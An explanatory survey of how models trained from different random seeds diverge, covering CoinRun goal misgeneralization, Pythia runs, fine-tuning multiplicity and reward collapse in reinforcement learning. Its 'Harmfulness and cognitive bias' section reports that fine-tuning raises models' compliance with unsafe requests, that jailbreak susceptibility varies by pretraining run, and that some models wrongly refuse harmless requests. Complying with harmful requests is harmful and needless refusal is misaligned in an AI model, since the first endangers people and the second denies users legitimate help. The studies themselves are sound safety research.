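"Go right" describes the agent's policy but not its critic, which the training method pairs with the policy to estimate future reward. The two learned different substitutes for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the policy went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall.

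Unlike the BERT copies, the CoinRun agents behaved consistently across several seeds, so chance seems to have mattered more for BERT and the prior more for CoinRun. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although the training reward hadn't favored color over shape. When a prior is this consistent, methods that look for differences between seeds can miss underspecification.

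### What more data can settle

More training data helps only if the new examples distinguish between the rules. A million more levels with the coin at the far right would still reward both CoinRun rules equally. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

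That improvement reflects a very small difference in reward. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the changed levels, it loses 45% of the reward on 2% of levels, or 0.9% overall. At a tolerance of 1% of the maximum reward, "go right" would still count as equally good. A tolerance below 0.9% would exclude it. When every coin was at the far right, no tolerance could exclude "go right" because it lost no reward. Stronger optimization of the reward can therefore narrow the range of rules once the data include levels where the rules earn different rewards.

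The difference may need to be much larger than it was in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the top right corner and then with it anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the cheese perfectly.

Data can separate the rules without looking more varied. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects were the same. Their best type of model was almost perfect on new objects of the kind used in fine-tuning, whichever kind that was. After fine-tuning on plain squiggles, it averaged 98% on three other kinds of object. After fine-tuning on colored, textured shapes, it averaged only 69%,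 apparently because it could compare colors or textures and ignore shape, which the squiggles didn't allow. However, fine-tuning on squiggles also produced more variation between seeds. One of the five seeds did much worse than the others, whereas the runs on colored shapes showed no such split.

Adding training data can make a model worse on inputs that differ from that data. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight prediction tasks, including flight delays and bank fraud, with between 10,000 and about ten million examples. More data usually helped, even when the test data came from a later period or a different mix of cases. But on several tasks, once the training set passed roughly a million examples, neural networks kept improving on data like the training data while getting worse on the shifted data.

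This happened when the researchers used validation data that resembled the training data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When they used validation data from the shifted conditions instead, performance on the shifted test generally held steady or improved. Rubachev and colleagues measured average performance, so their results are evidence that extra data can favor the wrong rule, but not that it makes models trained from different random seeds less alike.

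### Situations that a good policy stops visiting

In reinforcement learning, the policy partly determines which inputs the score covers. Suppose an agent moves through a deterministic world of 20 cells, with four possible moves in each, and the best route involves moves in eight cells. The agent's choices in the other 12 cells don't affect its reward, so 4¹², or about 17 million, policies tie for best. An agent that moves at random can end up in any cell, so its reward depends on what it does in all of them. By this argument, a better policy visits fewer situations and leaves more of its behavior unconstrained.

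*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) provides a theory and some evidence. In one of its mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start that indicates which of two goals will give a reward. The best policy is to go up for green and down for purple. Once the agent does this reliably, it can infer the color from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's attempts, then tested them in a version of the maze where a patch of ice pushed the agent onto the other path. Performance in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled into their routes, although they still did well in the original maze. The same happened in two other small environments.

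Keeping a broader record of experience prevented the decline. DQN, an algorithm that also learns from stored earlier attempts, still did well on the ice long after it had found the best policy. It got worse when it stored only the latest 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' moves with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but wasn't enough in one of the other worlds.

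Details of the algorithm also affect how agents behave in unfamiliar situations. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) compared two ways of grading an agent's actions in similar small worlds. Agents that learned from the raw value of each action formed the same kind of habit. Agents that learned from the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average, coped well when they left their usual routes. The advantage gives more weight to actions and situations that the current policy makes rare. This protection is evidently incomplete, since PPO normally uses advantages too. Suau found that it also depends on settings such as the batch size.

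All of this evidence comes from very simple worlds. It also concerns average performance over several seeds, so it supports the claim that behavior off the usual route gets worse with continued training. It doesn't show that this behavior becomes more varied, because every agent might form the same habit.

A better policy can visit more situations than a worse one. A CoinRun agent that dies at the first obstacle, for example, never sees the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which agents earn reward by collecting apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In longer episodes, they were skilled enough to destroy all the monsters, a situation that training rarely covered, and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.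 Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered that situation during training and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### Whether larger models differ less

If larger models learned the intended rule more reliably, models trained from different seeds would behave more alike on new inputs. The image results of D'Amour and colleagues are mixed. Pairs of the larger BiT models disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet photographs, half the rate for ResNet-50. But accuracy varied more among the BiT models than among the ResNet-50 models on ObjectNet and on images with altered contrast, and less on pixelated images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the BiT models all started from the same pretrained network while the ResNets started from scratch.

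On data like the training data, larger models' results don't reliably vary less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.8 percentage points for the smaller size and 2.2 for the larger. Correcting for the chance selection of test examples lowered these to 0.2 and 2.1. Fine-tuning the larger BERT is known to be unstable, so this may be weak evidence about size in general. *The FID Lottery* (2026) scores image generators by comparing generated images with real ones. The standard deviation between seeds stayed at about 1% to 2% of the average score at every model size and amount of training.

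Most recent research on model size under distribution shift measures average accuracy instead of the spread between seeds. The average doesn't always improve with size. Rubachev and colleagues found that enlarging their neural networks beyond a moderate size brought little or no consistent benefit on shifted data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that larger models of one type did better on two benchmarks with shifted data, but on a third, a model did significantly worse than one that was less than a fifth of its size.

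Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, come closest to a direct test. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and more runs succeeded as the models grew further. They saw a similar change from split to consistent results between two sizes of a pretrained language model, though the task was part of its training data.

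That pattern implies that increasing model size can first widen the spread between runs and then narrow it. If a share p of runs succeeds and the rest fail completely, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which rises from 0.09 when 10% succeed to 0.25 when half do, then falls back to 0.09 when 90% do. How the model grows also matters. Transformers with only one layer added numbers of familiar length perfectly but failed on longer ones at every width tested, so results were consistent across seeds only because every run failed.

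## How much language models differ from one random seed to the next

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Researchers can compare models trained from different seeds by calculating how far apart these probabilities are. This comparison is finer than checking whether each model succeeds at a task, since two models that both fail can fail differently.

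The best possible score also leaves less room for variation in pretraining than in the coloring task. Pretraining loss is lowest when a model gives every token its true probability in that context. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, point out that models with a perfect fit would therefore all assign the same probabilities. Differences between seeds reflect what the models have not yet learned, but they don't shrink steadily as the loss falls.

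### Models that improve while moving apart

Fehlauer and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the family to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same text and settings, and the seed changed only the starting weights and the shuffling of the text. Fehlauer and colleagues took five runs per size and calculated

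D = average of Σ p₁(w) · log( p₁(w) / p₂(w) )

Here p₁(w) and p₂(w) are the probabilities that two runs give to token w. The sum covers all tokens, and the average covers contexts and pairs of runs. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two trained models, and it is zero when they make identical predictions. It went through four phases during training.

| Steps | Difference between runs | What the models predict |
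|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Roughly constant | Every token is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Tokens follow their overall frequency, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Context starts to matter |
| 2,000 to 128,000 | Falls slowly, mostly in larger models | Patterns from earlier in the text help predict what follows |

The loss fell throughout, even in the third phase, when the runs were diverging. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the next word is "Paris". Early on, two models both give "Paris", "London" and "Rome" 10% each and divide the rest identically among other words. Each has a loss of 3.3 bits on this word, and the divergence between them is zero. Later, one model gives the three cities 50%, 40% and 10%, and the other gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Each model's loss has fallen to 1 bit, but the divergence has risen to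 0.6 bits. Both models have learned that the text calls for a European capital, but they give different probabilities to "London" and "Rome".

After step 2,000, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words, and of function words such as "the" and "of", became fairly similar across runs. Predictions of rare words ended further apart than those of untrained models, and predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives stayed further apart than those of function words. Because function words are so frequent, an average over all tokens makes the runs look more alike than they are on the words that carry most of the meaning.

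These results come from small models and 4,662 tokens of English text. The last phase is also the hardest to interpret. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two of the ten runs at the largest size as outliers with sudden spikes in loss. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of those runs, including one outlier, which probably makes the largest models look less alike than they usually are. But training changed the weights less and less toward the end of each run, which may account for some of the late convergence.

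Runs with similar scores on multiple-choice tests also disagreed on many individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across the ten runs at each model size. They measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000, even though each model's answers kept getting closer to its own final ones. For two models that choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means giving the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

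Some tests show much less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and the gap exceeded 0.160 in only a tenth of cases. The scale compresses differences near or below chance, so these results mainly show that the seeds learned about equally well the phenomena they did learn.

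Occasionally the seed determines whether pretraining goes well. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of an ordinary recipe, scored by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Five runs ended between 19.0 and 19.7, and three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Those three models are worse, and a small tolerance would exclude them from the Rashomon set.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

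A small average difference can hide a large difference in one ability. Zhao and colleagues, whose addition experiments split into successes and failures, found similar splits in language tasks. Pretraining a modern language model dozens of times was too expensive, so they reset Qwen2.5's final attention layer and output layer to random weights. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, with 80 runs for each mixture.

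With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model (0.5 billion weights) scored close to zero on MMLU. With 10%, the copies formed two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The copies near zero scored worse than guessing because they failed to give a valid answer. The seed mostly affected whether a copy recovered the multiple-choice format, and had much less effect on how well it knew the subjects. The copies also shared all their other weights, so 80 complete pretraining runs might vary more, or in other ways.

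In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The examples were consistent with two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the first auxiliary verb. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim does bark", which the second rule wrongly turns into "Can the dog that swim does bark?" Other training sentences favored one rule without ruling out the other. When 10% of these sentences favored the correct rule, the 80 runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100% on sentences that separate the rules. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when all of these training sentences favored the correct one.

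Making the models larger increased the differences between runs. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Networks with six layers were individually more consistent, but most runs scored 100% while some scored 0%.

An average over seeds can't show whether runs score alike or split between success and failure. If 70% of a model's runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 70%, the same as if every run scored 70%. Training a few seeds may not reveal the split either, because three runs would all succeed 34% of the time, and a researcher would then conclude that the seed made no difference. Averages can also obscure the effect of model size. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the average score rose fairly smoothly as the models grew, while the most common score jumped suddenly. Reporting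 the share of runs that succeed, along with the average among those runs, would show both changes.

The training losses of the 80 Qwen copies formed a single smooth peak, with no sign of the split. The two groups still appeared when the researchers replaced exam accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the split wasn't just an effect of marking answers right or wrong.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation involving *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on when predicting the next one. The researchers tested the ten Pythia runs at each size on simple prompts, including one that starts repeating a sequence of numbers for the model to continue. A run typically went from giving the right number almost no probability to giving it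 a high probability within a short stretch of training. The timing depended on the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million weights.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues recorded the attention patterns in a run's first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the previous checkpoint. Changing 16 heads in this way recovered most of the improvement. In an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern, nudging a network toward that pattern made it learn almost immediately, and adding heads helped networks learn faster. A larger model may therefore be more consistent across seeds partly because it learns the useful pattern sooner. If every run eventually learns the pattern, the difference between seeds disappears unless training stops too early. The main tests used single prompts, so they are evidence about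 narrow skills.

### Equal scores and different answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds its own randomness. Researchers call the differences between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data, but with different seeds, *fine-tuning multiplicity*. The 100 copies of BERT that disagreed about word order are one example, though they differed mostly on unusual sentences. Fine-tuned models can also get equal scores on a test while disagreeing on its ordinary questions.

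In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. For each task, they measured how much accuracy varied across seeds and how often two of the five models gave the same answer.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Two models agree | Both are correct |
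|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 94.5% | 0.2 | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 0.2 | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| Is a proposed answer correct? (MultiRC) | 79.0% | 12.2 | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| Which event is the cause or effect? (COPA) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 67.6% | 57.0% |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 79.1% | 58.0% |

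On BoolQ, accuracy was almost identical across seeds, yet two models disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so one model must be right whenever they disagree. If each is right in about half of those cases, their accuracies stay about the same. At their error rates, the models could have disagreed on up to 30% of the questions. They disagreed on far fewer because they mostly made the same mistakes.

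Accuracy on COPA and MultiRC varied by more than 12 points between random seeds, which suggests that some runs barely learned the task. Most of those models wouldn't count as equally good under a reasonable tolerance for differences in accuracy.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those, leaving the original ones fixed. Scores varied between seeds by roughly twice as much as the usual error bar allows for, because that error bar covers only the chance selection of test questions. A difference between two training recipes could therefore come from the seed alone.

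When models make decisions about individuals, their answers in each case can matter more than their overall accuracy. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, studied language models that classify rows of a table, where a row might describe a credit applicant or a patient. They turned each row into sentences and fine-tuned the language model T0 with 40 random seeds. They counted models within 2 percentage points of a reference model's accuracy as equally good, and measured the share of rows on which at least two of these models disagreed. This share ranged from 6% to 29% across six datasets and three amounts of training data, while two randomly chosen models disagreed on 2% to 11% of rows. Most pairs of models would therefore give most people the same result, but considerably more people would get conflicting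 results when all 40 models are compared.

More training examples did not reliably reduce the conflicts. On a dataset about cars, going from 64 to 512 examples raised accuracy from 81% to 94% and cut the share of conflicting rows from 19% to 8%. On a heart disease dataset, the same change raised accuracy from 78% to 82%, but the share of conflicting rows tripled from 6% to 18%. On a bank's marketing data, the share of conflicting rows rose from 11% to 14% even though accuracy rose from 66% to 81%.

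Hamman and colleagues also found that a model could be confident about a row on which other seeds gave a different answer. They proposed estimating the risk from one model by slightly altering the row's numerical representation inside the model and checking whether the confidence changes:

S(x) = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Here f(x) is the model's confidence in its answer for row x, and the xᵢ are the altered versions. If the confidence is 0.9 for the row and for every altered version, S is 0.9. If it drops to 0.3 for half of the altered versions, S is 0.3. On a dataset about income, this score had an absolute correlation of 0.96 with disagreement between pairs of models, compared with 0.62 for confidence alone. On the German credit data, confidence alone did slightly better.

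The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee. Under certain assumptions, the confidence of an ideal target model is at least S − ε with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−kε²/32), where k is the number of altered versions and ε is a margin of error. With the 30 versions the researchers used and a margin of 0.2, the guaranteed probability is only 4%. Raising it to 95% would take about 2,400 versions, so the case for the method rests on the measured correlations.

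### Harmfulness and cognitive bias

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that nobody intended to train. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary questions and answers with the safety-related examples removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each fulfilled.

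Every combination led to more harmful behavior than the original model's, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The seed made the most difference for Llama after four passes through a dataset called Dolly. The model fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that difference came from chance, because the models chose their words partly at random in that test, and even repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model gave varying results.

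The training data affected harmfulness more than the seed did. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less than when they used new content. The new content seems to account for most of the increase, with the seed shifting the result within a limited range.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports smaller differences for Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, after fine-tuning intended to make it safer. Between seeds, the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely differed by at most 0.023, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused differed by up to 0.080. These figures come from only two seeds, so they likely understate the full range. The comparison with Fraser and colleagues also can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of different training.

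In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of the seed with that of pretraining. They tested models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts the answer. For example, a model might recommend a larger budget share after a question that mentions 74%. The researchers scored each bias by comparing answers to prompts with and without the misleading element.

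One study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, mostly to see whether their biases depended on the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data. It took the dataset that other developers had used to fine-tune each model and trained both models on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination. Some biases changed substantially with the seed, from nearly absent in one run to strong in another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than exam scores did.

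The overall pattern of biases followed the pretrained model more than the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by each and measured how well separated the groups were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028. Both values are low, so the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" here includes the network's design as well as its pretraining data. The same ordering appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned by other people, which makes the finding more credible.

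Itzhak and colleagues didn't repeat the pretraining, so their experiment can't separate the influence of the pretraining recipe from random variation between runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that, after the same safety training, which harmful requests a model fails to refuse depends far more on its individual pretraining run than on the fine-tuning seed or the choice of pretraining data.

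### What brings the runs closer together

Increasing model size usually makes pretraining runs more alike, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this by combining several models' predictions and comparing the combined model's loss with the average loss of its members. If the combination averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then

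average loss − lowest possible loss = disagreement + loss the combination could still avoid

Disagreement here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the combined model to its members. Averaging the members removes this part of the error because they differ on it. The other part of the error includes the mistakes they share.

Across several families of models, mostly with members that differed only in their seed, disagreement fell in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. At those rates, a model ten times larger would have 17% to 37% less disagreement. Halving the disagreement would take at least 32 times as many weights, and several thousand times as many if the exponent is −0.08. The shared error fell faster, by 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase in size, though this estimate is less certain because nobody knows exactly what the lowest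 possible loss is. If these trends continue, models from different seeds will keep becoming more alike, but a growing share of their remaining error will be specific to each run.

This trend is an average over next-token predictions, so it is compatible with the grammar experiment, in which larger networks split between two rules. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement fell more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict. Disagreement was often higher on specialized text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary text, though it still fell with size.

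More training data reduced disagreement between seeds much less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, for models that predicted text one character at a time, disagreement changed little once training had passed 25 bytes of text per weight. They used their own models because the learning rate, which sets how much each step alters the weights, changes during public training runs and makes their checkpoints hard to compare. Their result casts some doubt on how much the extra text contributed to the late convergence in the Pythia models. In fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between the size of a task's training set and agreement between seeds. But the tasks also differed in difficulty and in kind, and Hamman and colleagues found no consistent effect when they varied the amount of data within each task. The content of the data could matter more than the amount.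 With a larger share of exam questions, all of Zhao and colleagues' smaller Qwen copies did at least as well as guessing, but increasing the share of sentences that favored the correct grammatical rule never got every run to follow it.

The effect of longer training varied by behavior. Additional steps let runs that learned the number-repetition task late catch up with the others, at least in the larger Pythia models, but did not change how much runs agreed on multiple-choice answers. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, further passes through the fine-tuning data either did not change harmfulness or increased it, and the gap between seeds was widest at the fourth pass.

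Starting from a shared model reduced disagreement much more than any of these. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a model part of the way, made copies, and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Copies that separated halfway through disagreed about 63% less than fully independent runs. According to the formula the researchers fitted to their results, sharing even the first tenth of training reduces disagreement by about 31%. Much of the difference between runs therefore arises early, which fits the sharp divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw in the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. Copies that continued training with LoRA disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as copies that updated all their weights.

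Most fine-tuning studies change the seed only after pretraining, and several use LoRA. They can show that equally accurate models disagree, but they probably understate how much two models would differ if a developer repeated training from the beginning.

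## Why reinforcement learning settles on one of several correct answers

Pretraining loss has one best set of predictions for each context, so models that fit the text perfectly must agree. A right-or-wrong reward has no such single target. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a policy's average reward is simply its total probability of being correct:

J(π) = sum of π(y) over all correct answers y

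Moving probability from one correct answer to another doesn't change this sum, so every division among the six colorings earned full reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies therefore have a perfect score, and that the reward is the same for all of them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, add that once a policy reaches this set, the reward no longer pushes it in any direction. The choice between correct answers has to come from something else, such as the starting model, the update rule, chance in sampling, or a term the developer adds to the reward.

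### How a small lead grows

The theory of Sinha and colleagues concerns the update rule. Their idealized model lists every possible answer and gives each one its own adjustable score z, called a *logit*. The policy turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all answers k)

Training raises or lowers each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. Working out that effect gives

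dz_i/dt = p_i · a_i

Here t is training time and a_i is the advantage of answer i, its reward minus the policy's average reward. The factor p_i appears because changing the logit of a rare answer hardly changes what the policy does. When the policy is trained on samples, p_i is also how often it produces answer i, so training seldom reinforces a rare answer.

The logarithm of p_i/p_j equals z_i − z_j, so the balance between two answers changes at the rate

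d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong one with a probability of 0.5. Its average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The rate is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is positive, so the more common answer pulls further ahead even though both earn the same reward.

From this, Sinha and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio rises linearly, that the ratio itself therefore grows exponentially, and that collapse is inevitable even without any sampling noise. The equation is right, but exponential growth would require the rate to stay at 0.05 or above. With tied rewards it can't. The advantage of a correct answer is 1 minus the average reward, which is just the probability w of a wrong answer. For two correct answers the equation becomes

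d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = w · (p_i − p_j)

As accuracy rises, w goes to zero and takes the rate with it.

This case is simple enough to solve. If z is an answer's logit, e^(−z) falls at the same speed for every correct answer, so the difference between any two of these values stays constant. The sum of all the logits is also constant. These constants determine the ratio between the answers' probabilities at each level of accuracy, and integrating gives the time needed to reach that level.

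| Chance of a wrong answer | First answer | Second answer | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 | 66 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 | about 560 |

By time 66, the ratio reaches 4.8, and the model still gives its second answer about one time in six. At a constant rate of 0.05, the ratio would have reached 40. The actual ratio never stops growing, so Sinha and colleagues are right that exact training ends in collapse if it goes on forever. But late in training, the ratio grows only roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the error rate. A developer who stops at 99% accuracy would get a lopsided model, and cutting the error rate by another factor of ten would make it much more lopsided. Two answers with exactly equal starting probabilities would stay equal throughout.

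The slow finish is a general feature of this kind of training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that when K possible answers start out equally likely, the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most 5K²/t. The paper also gives an example in which a worse answer's higher starting probability can delay training for a long time. When the best of three answers started at 5% and a worse one at 1%, training came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved toward the worse answer and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

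### What sampling adds

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers rather than computing it exactly. Even if two correct answers are equally likely, a group of eight correct samples splits four to four only 27% of the time, so most updates favor one of them by chance.

In its plain form, REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest method of this kind, multiplies each update by the reward itself instead of the advantage. Suppose the model no longer makes mistakes and splits its responses 60 to 40 between two correct answers. Its logits don't change on average, but each update raises the probability of whichever answer the model sampled. The split therefore drifts randomly until one answer has nearly all the probability and the model rarely samples the other.

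GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method behind many reasoning models, makes few updates when accuracy is near perfect. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. At an error rate of 1% on a prompt, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a mistake, so the other 92% produce no update.

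When a group does contain a mistake, dividing by the standard deviation makes the update larger. If a share μ of the group is correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − μ)/μ). With seven correct answers out of eight, that is 0.38, compared with 0.125 without the division. In the exact version of the example above, the division multiplies the updates to all the logits by the same factor. The ratio between the two answers at any given accuracy therefore stays the same, but the model reaches that accuracy sooner. It reaches 99% at time 12 instead of 66, and 99.9% at time 36 instead of about 560. The same amount of training would therefore take the model much further toward collapse.

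Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyze a case with several equally good answers, one bad answer, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that under either REINFORCE or a simplified GRPO with a small enough step size, the policy converges to giving a single good answer with probability 1 as training continues indefinitely. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, so a model may still vary its answers when the developer stops training.

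Lochab and colleagues simulated a small policy with three correct outputs. The output that started with the highest probability was sampled more often, got larger updates and eventually took nearly all the probability. When all three started with equal probability, training still collapsed onto one of them, but which one was arbitrary. They also describe a point past which an answer is unlikely to recover. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, and in all the other groups its probability can only fall as those of other correct answers rise. They call this pruning irreversible, which is reasonable for a policy that stores each answer separately. In a language model, different answers share weights, so training on other prompts might bring one back.

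Sharing weights also makes it uncertain how strong the drift toward the front-runner is in practice. The drift depends on how one measures the size of a training step. *Natural policy gradient* measures it by the change in probabilities rather than logits, and *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) shows that this method follows *replicator dynamics*, the equation biologists use for competing variants in a population. To leading order, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. This result matches a sentence in Sinha and colleagues' abstract better than their theorem does. For tied answers the difference is zero, so the leader has no built-in advantage.

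Training can settle on one of several equally rewarded answers by chance. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO's exact dynamics as favoring none of the equally correct answers, and finds that noise from finite batches makes the policy drift until only one answer, or a small group of them, is left. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a variant can take over a small population without being any fitter. The typical size of the fluctuations is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers sampled per prompt, so sampling four times as many answers halves the fluctuations.

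The two accounts predict different results across separate training runs. Under purely neutral drift, an answer's chance of winning equals its starting share among the correct answers. In the example, the first answer would win 60% of runs and the second 40%, so both would still appear across runs. If the leading answer also has a built-in advantage, it would win more than 60% of runs, and runs with different seeds would be more likely to settle on the same answer. Neither account describes a real language model exactly, but both explain why a single model can lose its variety even when all correct answers earn the same reward.

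An answer can start ahead only because there are more ways to reach it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. If every path were equally likely, the first would get 83% of visits. A policy trained with GRPO reached both destinations early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its visits were to the first, even with a bonus for randomness.

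### What the KL penalty aims for

As in the coloring task, a KL penalty breaks the tie. If π_ref is the starting model and r(y) is the reward for answer y, writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p_β)

where

p_β(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The only part that depends on the policy is its divergence from p_β, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So there is exactly one best policy, and it is p_β. It takes the starting model and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so they keep their starting ratio, whatever the value of β.

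Dymetman's example has five possible outputs, the first three of them correct. The starting probabilities are

(0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25)

As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches

(0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0)

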